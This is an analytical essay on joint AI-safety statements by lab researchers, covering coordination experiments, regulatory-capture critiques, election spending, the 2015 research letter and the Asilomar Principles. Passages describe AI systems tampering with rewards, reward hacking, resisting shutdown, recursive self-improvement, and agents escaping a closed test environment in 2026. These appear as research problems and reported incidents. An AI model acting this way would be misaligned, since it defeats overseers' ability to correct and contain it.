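Much therefore depends on whether the real figure is closer to 3 or to 5. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race might kill everyone will see little value in winning it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote when he signed in 2026 that probably no nation would win such a race and "we will all lose together". Someone who doubts the danger, or thinks their own lab would be the safest winner, will see a much larger prize. Financial incentives also make the prize look larger, since Axios put the share of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%. The labs' racing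 doesn't show which figure is closer, because in both games a lab that paces alone gets the worst result.

### Experiments with promises

Economists have tested Aumann's objection by paying people to play such games. For *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) recruited 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the sessions with messages, one player in each pair first marked on a slip of paper which action she intended to take. In a game with the same two-thirds threshold as the example of the two labs, pairs reached the better outcome 21% of the time without messages and 84% of the time with them. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79% of the senders promised to cooperate but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

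These results suggest that non-binding promises can help players coordinate in an assurance game, despite Aumann's argument. But Charness found that the order of events mattered. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew it, only 38% of pairs reached the better outcome. Results varied so much between groups that Charness couldn't distinguish them statistically from play without messages. This weakens the case that statements on AI help labs coordinate, because labs plan training runs and buy chips well in advance and may have settled their course before anyone asks their chief executives to sign.

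Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got less encouraging results from 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. The players in each pair announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. In the first game, the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to take it had no reason to mislead anyone. Announcements raised the share of pairs reaching the better outcome from 2% to 70%. Clark and colleagues then changed the payoffs slightly so that such a player did have a reason to mislead, as in Aumann's objection, and announcements raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5%. When both players announced the better action, both took it in 93% of cases in the first game and 25% in the second.

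The greater risk in the Manchester game doesn't explain the difference. A player there had to be seven-eighths sure that her partner would choose the better action before it made sense to choose it herself, but Charness included a game with the same threshold and 86% of his pairs succeeded. He suggested that two simultaneous announcements might be harder to interpret than one, that people might trust a written message more than a computer message, and that the groups of students might have differed. A joint statement looks more like the Manchester arrangement because both sides announce their intentions together, which is a reason to give the lower figure more weight.

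In a third Manchester game, each player got 900 points if both took the safe action, nearly as much as the 1,000 for the better outcome. Players had good reason to be truthful, but about half the announcements were for the safe action, and most pairs ended up taking it. If labs think racing together is almost as good as pacing together, public talk could likewise help them settle on racing.

### Repeated dealings and verification

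The students played for about $10 against strangers. Labs deal with the same few rivals for years, so a lab that breaks a promise may suffer for it later.

This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and a lab racing alone gets 5. Each lab agrees to pace until it catches the other racing, and to race from then on. A lab that cheats gains 1 a month (5 instead of 4) until its rival notices, and then loses 2 a month (2 instead of 4). Over a year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. Farrell and Rabin describe the same strategy for two companies that hold back output to raise prices. They add that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, which suggests that such talk sometimes works.

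A lab gains less by cheating if its rivals can detect it sooner. The tools that the 2026 signers requested may therefore matter more for coordination than the signatures. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signers, wanted international coordination to be "credible, verifiable". *Coordinated Pausing* proposes tying joint pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, so that labs would know in advance what should make them stop. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Acting on that view is harder than agreeing with it in a survey, because a rival might not pause.

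The calculation also assumes that a cheated lab can still catch up. If a few months of hidden work on self-improving systems gave the cheating lab a lead that nobody could close, its rival would have no way to punish it. Many signers fear such sudden acceleration. If they are right, the prospect of future dealings does less to deter cheating, and labs would need to detect it within weeks.

### A standard to hold labs to

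A signed text might also change the payoffs by giving employees, journalists and legislators something to quote when a lab acts against it. Suppose a lab that races while its rival keeps to the statement loses 2 through resignations, bad publicity and hostile questions from legislators. Its payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Acting against the statement would then carry a penalty even if signing it did not, which would bring the signature closer to a costly signal.

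Some employees already quote their leaders in this way. Wolfe began his comment with OpenAI's stated position that humans should stay in control of AI development and that democratic processes should decide its pace. He then argued for more transparency about how labs train their most advanced models and use them internally. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, noted in her comment on the 2026 statement that Demis Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Anthropic mentioned in its endorsement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so the company would find it hard to dismiss the text later as the opinion of a few employees.

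None of these comments is known to have changed a lab's decision, and vague wording makes it harder to press the labs. A legislator could ask Altman whether AI is now progressing so fast that the world needs to pace it, which OpenAI said might happen one day. But OpenAI didn't specify how fast that would be in its endorsement, so he could answer "not yet" indefinitely.

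## The view that the statements serve the companies

Critics who take the third view agree that the statements have effects but think the signers' employers get most of the benefit. They don't have to believe the signers are lying, because a company's lobbyists can quote a sincere warning as easily as an insincere one.

Critics say the warnings advertise how powerful AI products are, invite rules that burden smaller rivals, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Each of these accusations needs different evidence.

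### Warnings as publicity

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on AI that again complained that talk at other labs was "so filled with doom". The technology newsletter TBPN, in *Zuck's AI Vision*, read the passage as a criticism of "fear based marketing". The idea is that a product dangerous enough to end civilisation must also be extremely capable, and so worth a lot of money. The blogger Daly credits a version of this argument to the writer Cory Doctorow, in which AI tools have real uses, but those uses can't justify the sums invested, so the industry needs a story about a mythical future. Daly also applies the argument to Zuckerberg, who rejects the doom but still assumes that superintelligence is near and could seize control.

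The labs have reasons to look powerful. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, less than two months before Pacing the Frontier, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each. It can also be hard to describe a danger without praising the product. When Amodei called for stricter rules that summer, part of his evidence was that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model had disrupted cybersecurity around the world.

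But a joint statement is a poor advertisement for any one company. None of the five statements promotes a particular product, and if they persuade investors that AI is powerful, Meta gains as much as Anthropic, even though Zuckerberg didn't sign. Some signers were also worried before they had much to sell. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, argues that Altman and Amodei at least have a long record of concern, whether or not their business interests have since compromised them.

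Frightening the public also hurts the companies politically. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that candidates now find it harder to accept the AI industry's money, partly because of the industry's own warnings of catastrophe. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Fear of extinction probably had little effect on those votes, since people who oppose local data centres mostly cite the environment and their quality of life. Still, companies that need towns to accept data centres have good reason not to alarm residents.

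### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large tech companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. That same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

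Zuckerberg's version is about power. Semafor reported that he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a ...". In his August essay, quoted in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), he rejected the claim that the technology is so dangerous that the only safe option is "an extreme concentration of power".

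A safety rule can help a large company if it burdens smaller competitors more. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $40 million pays half. The rule takes some of the large lab's money but may also remove a competitor. If regulators could also order developers to withdraw a model, those who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have trouble complying because they can't recall copies that people already have.

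Whether a slowdown would favour the leading labs depends on how governments design it. Suppose one lab's best model scores 100 on a test of ability and its rival's scores 90. If governments forbid models that score above 105, the rival can catch up, but if they let each lab improve by five points a year, the leader stays ahead indefinitely. The 2026 signers didn't choose between such designs.

The Chinese government's objection concerns countries more than companies. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to bar sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese use of computing power in foreign data centres. Two days after the essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said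 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, in Xinhua's wording (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

Export controls would plainly help Anthropic, since Chinese companies often sell powerful models for less. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Her question is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, but less of one for the July statement, whose signers asked for an international effort.

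The people who allege capture also have interests of their own. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, describes Zuckerberg as trying to keep anyone from hindering Meta while it catches up. LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models, and Beijing has its own AI industry to protect. These interests don't make the critics wrong, but if a financial interest discredits the labs' warnings, it also discredits these complaints.

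### What the companies lobbied for

If the labs wanted to capture regulation, their lobbyists should have asked for heavy rules that the labs could afford and others couldn't. OpenAI's record in Europe doesn't fit this prediction well. The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials in September 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The draft that the European Parliament approved the month of his report didn't treat them that way, though it gave their developers some lighter duties.

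In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Later that month he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the new law. He withdrew the threat within days and then signed the statement on extinction.

This apparent inconsistency is weak evidence of capture. A high-risk label would have applied to small developers of general-purpose models as well as to OpenAI, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals might have welcomed it. OpenAI behaved more like an ordinary company that favours regulation in general but resists specific rules that would affect it. The theory that signing has no downside explains this equally well.

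Anthropic has gone further in supporting rules that would bind it. It backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. In 2026 it proposed that outside experts test the most capable models and that a government agency be able to block dangerous ones. According to The Decoder, the plan would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

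Under these thresholds the start-up in the example would pay nothing. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, far more than the large lab's 0.2% but probably not enough to ruin the company. Someone who wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them. The proposal could still benefit Anthropic if the company already does most of what the rules require and its large rivals don't. But a sincere lab would want the same rules, because it can be careful without falling behind only if its rivals must be careful too.

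### What they paid for

Election spending is better evidence of what people at the companies want than a signature is, because it costs them something. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with a position on regulation close to Sacks's. The network wants light rules and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a website that tracks such spending, lists gifts of $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. By the site's count, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on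 50 races.

The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. That may matter little in practice, since paying for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

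Meta has separate committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, lists $65 million in two committees that were dormant and only $1.9 million in spending.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the total for Bores at $19 million, counting several groups that favour safety rules. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you". In October Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

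OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic financed opposing sides in the fight over AI regulation. If the frontier labs were using warnings to win rules that suited them all, their leaders should have funded the same side. Of the companies that endorsed the 2026 statement, Anthropic had spent its money most consistently with it, while OpenAI endorsed it ten months after Brockman had given millions to fight strict regulation. His donation was personal, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, but it does show that a company's endorsement can be a poor guide to its leaders' politics.

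The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, sees less difference between the camps. By its count, AI developers, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million before the midterms, and it argues that spending on this scale drowns out everyone else. The complaint is fair even when the donors disagree, because voters' other worries about AI, such as lost jobs, may get less attention than the dispute between the labs.

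### Attention to present harms

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, responded to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power that were already happening. After the extinction statement, the editors of Nature made a similar complaint, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated talk of apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

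The labs would benefit if people who worried about a future superintelligence stopped asking about biased decisions or deepfakes, for which a company could be held responsible today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people's concern shifts in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Separate groups read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening paragraphs that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

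The existential stories made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who read those stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they had tested. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

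These results count against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. A legislature that spends a year on a bill about extinction may never reach one on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Researchers would have to compare hearings, laws and research budgets before and after the statements to settle the matter.

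### Whether the signers share their employers' interests

Many signers of the earlier statements were academics with no AI company to promote. Some may have gained grants or attention for their field, but they had little reason to want rules that protected OpenAI from start-ups.

This view is harder to assess for lab employees. Those who own shares have a financial interest even if they aren't executives, because their shares gain value if investors think the company's models are powerful. But employees have repeatedly acted against their employers' wishes. The right-to-warn signers wanted to limit companies' power over former staff, and other employees backed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI opposed.

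In the clearest example, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future in the autumn of 2026, telling staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Curi attributes his decision partly to an internal revolt at OpenAI. She also reports that AI safety advocates, including researchers at the labs, spent $48 million on that year's elections. People who were only helping their employer with its publicity would probably not have fought its president over his donations.

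### Who should sign, and when

If the third view is right, a company's commercial position should determine which statements its leaders sign. Leading labs should support rules that preserve their lead, and companies that are behind or give their models away should object. The other views lead to different predictions. If signing has no downside, almost any company might sign, and if signing helps rivals coordinate, the signers should mostly be those who fear the race, whatever their position in it.

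The evidence on chief executives partly fits this view. Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to catch up, did not sign the 2023 or 2026 statements. The heads of the leading American labs did not sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, since a ban would have taken away their most valuable prospect. The head of Z.ai, who had less of a lead to lose, signed it. The pattern is much weaker among employees, since Meta's chief scientist and staff of Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, signed the 2026 statement.

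A change in the companies' rankings would be a better test. The view that the statements serve the companies would look much stronger if Anthropic fell well behind and then stopped supporting pacing, or if Meta took the lead and then began warning about the dangers of superintelligence. It would look weaker if a leading lab kept supporting a rule that let its rivals catch up.

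## The 2015 research letter and the 2017 Asilomar Principles

AI companies have had almost twelve years to act on the 2015 research letter and almost ten to act on the Asilomar Principles, so these two statements provide the longest record of what labs do after their people sign. Signing was also easier then, because OpenAI did not exist when the letter appeared, Anthropic was six years away, and nobody was spending billions of dollars to train a single model.

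### The meeting behind the letter

The letter came out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, invited AI researchers from universities and companies to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names eleven people on the scientific organising committee, five of whom worked for companies that built AI: DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Google's director of research, Peter Norvig; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The organisers kept the press out, and participants could not share one another's remarks without permission.

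One session covered jobs and another covered the law on self-driving cars. On Sunday afternoon, participants debated whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, was science or fiction. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke, and Legg sat on the panel.

According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, the conference led to a set of research priorities. The institute published these with the open letter six days after the conference ended. The letter was mild, referring to "potential pitfalls" without mentioning extinction. Its signers recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

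The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signers includes seven people from DeepMind, among them all three founders. Norvig, Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and several others from the rest of Google signed. So did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Horvitz and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed.

Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so those two groups were hardly rivals. LeCun and Hassabis did work for rival companies, and both signed the 2015 letter, though LeCun later accused Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Both could support it at the time because more safety research threatened neither of their employers, and any lab could use the published results.

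### What the research agenda asked for

The Future of Life Institute's attached agenda, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford and the physicist Max Tegmark, was much more specific than the letter. Hassabis and Horvitz were among those who commented on it. The short-term part covers economics, law and computer science, and divides the computer science into four problems:

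- **Verification:** how to prove that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** how people can correct a system once it is running.

Verification isn't enough if the requirement is wrong. Suppose engineers prove that a robot vacuum cleaner will clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet that requirement by repeatedly emptying its dirt onto the floor and cleaning it up again. The proof is sound, but the engineers should have required a clean floor.

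The long-term part covers systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. Such a system might tamper with its reward signal, or resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed work on systems that infer what people want by watching them, and on "corrigible" systems, which don't try to stop people from correcting them or shutting them down. They also noted that a system that redesigns itself would ideally prove that its successor was safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from proving in any simple way that a similar system is reliable.

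"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the 2015 letter, argued that the probability of superintelligence only had to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. It did not claim that superintelligence was likely, so a researcher who thought it very improbable could accept the argument and sign the letter.

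### Musk's gift and the first grants

By 15 January Musk had given $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Most of it was for technical work, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

The evidence that the signatures helped is unusually direct. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that seeing such widespread agreement among researchers had moved Musk to fund the programme. Musk gave the same reason at the time: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them.

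But Kumar was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which received the money and had reason to credit its own letter. Musk also needed little persuading. He was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had spoken at the Puerto Rico meeting, and signed the letter himself. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later added its own money, says the gift followed the conference and doesn't credit the letter. The signatures may have helped in a more practical way, by giving a donor who already feared AI a list of competent people to fund.

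In July 2015 the institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Musk was to give $6 million of this, so Open Philanthropy supplied roughly the other million. The average team got less than $190,000 for up to three years' work. By comparison, Google had reportedly paid around £400 million for DeepMind the year before.

Three of the projects were on learning human preferences from behaviour, the approach that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had recommended. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a system could behave cautiously in situations its designers had not imagined. Another grant paid for work on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that institutes at the two universities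 shared £1 million, more than a fifth of the total.

This grant programme would probably not have existed in 2015 without the meeting and the letter. But the companies whose researchers signed the letter didn't fund it, and the known recipients worked at universities and nonprofits. The grants are only indirect evidence that the letter changed what labs did, since they affected the labs through people and ideas that later moved there.

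### Safety research enters the labs

The best-known work of this kind, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared in June 2016. It set out five research problems for a field that had mostly argued about distant scenarios. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were at Stanford and Berkeley.

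"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (a negative side effect), or switch off its own cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). People can't check everything it does, so it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone without asking about each object (scalable oversight). It should try out mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in a power socket (safe exploration). And what it learned in an office shouldn't make it dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

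Two of these six people, Steinhardt and Christiano, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter, and one of the institute's grants supported Christiano. Amodei and colleagues thanked nine people for detailed comments. Four of the nine, including Legg and Sutskever, had signed the letter, and a fifth, Victoria Krakovna, had helped organise the conference.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions the letter only briefly, in a survey of related efforts. Amodei and his colleagues credited earlier informal posts by two members of their group as an inspiration, and drew on a large technical literature that predated the letter. They also stayed away from the debate about superintelligence, which they thought could become needlessly speculative. Some version of their work would probably have appeared without the letter, though perhaps later and with fewer people at rival labs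 ready to read a draft.

Other researchers drew on both documents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long agenda from 2020, shares the letter's aim of keeping AI robust and beneficial, and presents many of its proposals as ways of pursuing the 2015 priorities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the five problems as a standard classification, then compares three of them with real accidents to find what the classification leaves out.

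By 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI had researchers working on safety full-time. That June, researchers from the two rival labs jointly published a method for training AI from human preferences. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and after about 900 choices a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip. The work pursued one of the 2015 letter's research priorities.

The letter probably deserves little credit for these teams. Google had reportedly promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board when it bought the company, a year before the letter, and Legg had been worried about advanced AI since before then. The preference method also proved commercially useful, since OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions. A lab may therefore fund this sort of safety research simply to improve its products.

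OpenAI is the hardest consequence to classify. Musk and Sutskever, who both attended the Puerto Rico meeting, helped found it in December 2015 with Sam Altman and others. In an email to Musk that May, Altman had written that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The meeting may have strengthened the founders' concern about safety, but they responded by creating a new competitor to Google.

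### Twenty-three principles and a 90% rule

In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, and this time the organisers wanted a list of principles. GeekWire noted that scientists had met at the same place in 1975 to discuss limits on biotechnology.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed the Asilomar Principles. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a draft, surveyed the invitees and revised the draft heavily. At the meeting, small groups added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everyone which versions they supported and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% accepted.

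A 90% rule lets any 11 people in a room of 100 block a sentence. Suppose 15 of the 100 work for companies that would refuse to let rivals inspect their safety tests. "Labs should cooperate on safety" might get 97 votes, but "labs should open their safety tests to rivals" could get at most 85. Only the first would pass, even if everyone else preferred the second.

The 23 Asilomar principles are hard to break, partly because many don't specify who must act. The one on military AI states only that an arms race "should be avoided". In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had suggested judging AI policies partly by whether anyone could enforce them and check compliance, and few of the principles would score well. In *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, Grebey quotes the Future of Life Institute's acknowledgement that the list was "certainly open to differing interpretations".

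Senior people from all the leading labs of the time supported the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple among the signers, and claims the support of research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI. A 2023 legislative analysis counted almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 other people among the signers.

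Some of the researchers who signed had reservations. Dan Weld of the University of Washington said that, as a scientist, he agreed with the Asilomar principle that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he was bothered by what he took to be its hidden message, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI to kill people, so it would be wrong to read his signature as support for preparing for superintelligence.

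Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but wasn't invited to Asilomar, had a different complaint. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, published by SSEC, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, he wrote that he and two colleagues could have argued for a strong principle on transparency. The final list calls for a culture of transparency and for ways to find out why a system caused harm, but Hibbard wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. That would have required considerably more of companies.

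### Cooperation on safety

Principle 5 in the Future of Life Institute's list says that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". OpenAI made a more demanding promise in its charter of April 2018, fifteen months after Asilomar. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

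Such a promise could make a race safer. Suppose a careful lab is six months ahead of OpenAI and needs nine months to test its system properly. If OpenAI keeps racing, the careful lab has to cut its tests short or lose its lead. If the lab expects OpenAI to stop and help, it can take all nine months.

OpenAI is not known to have invoked this clause. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. If he was right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were presumably getting close too. OpenAI still went on competing with both.

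That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to the goal. The promise also applies only to a rival that gets close first, so a company that believes it is ahead never has to act. For a rival to rely on the promise, OpenAI would have needed to let an outsider decide when the condition was met.

Labs have sometimes cooperated as principle 5 recommends. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Each company could find problems the other had missed, at some risk of embarrassment. But the models were already on sale, so neither lab had to delay a release.

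There is also evidence of the corner-cutting that the principle was meant to prevent. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI revised its safety framework that same month, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it promised to announce any change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

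OpenAI's reasoning is understandable, since its safeguards protect the public less if people can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. But if every lab adopted such a clause, one company's carelessness could allow all the others to lower their standards. Principle 5 called for labs to cooperate to prevent this.

### Control of self-improving systems

Principle 22 has become more relevant with time. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. No such system existed in 2017, but by 2026 the automation of AI research was the main worry of the signatories of Pacing the Frontier.

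The word "designed" in principle 22 leaves a large gap. A lab may build a model to write software for paying customers and then use it to help develop the next model. If the process speeds up enough, the result is recursive self-improvement, but the lab could truthfully say that the principle had never applied to it because nobody designed a system for that purpose.

The labs' own rules are more exact. OpenAI's 2025 framework made self-improvement one of the three kinds of risk the company tracks most closely. OpenAI has promised to halt development at the "critical" level of this risk. One sign of that level is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks instead of about five months) and keeps doing so for several months.

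Unlike the Asilomar wording, a threshold like this lets an outsider with the right data tell whether a lab has crossed it. But OpenAI chose the threshold, takes the measurements and can rewrite the rule. By the time a lab has confirmed several months of such progress, it may have trained several generations of models, which is late to start applying strict controls. OpenAI's framework also accepts an earlier sign, an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist.

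The controls have sometimes failed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment. They weren't redesigning themselves, but a lab that can't reliably contain its present agents isn't yet able to meet principle 22 for more capable ones. The principle may still have had some influence, since people who debated it in 2017 later helped write the labs' policies. But in almost ten years, the signers' companies did not agree on what "strict" means or let anyone else check their controls.

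### Autonomous weapons

Researchers had campaigned against autonomous weapons before Asilomar, in an open letter of July 2015. The letter had about 1,500 signatures at its release and more than 17,000 later, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Its signers included leading figures at DeepMind, Facebook and IBM. Principle 18 of the 2017 Asilomar Principles was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the principles, thought such a race was already "happening amongst militaries around the world".

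In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge whose signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed, and DeepMind joined as an organisation.

Google had adopted its own restriction a month earlier. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and some had resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to pursue certain applications, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

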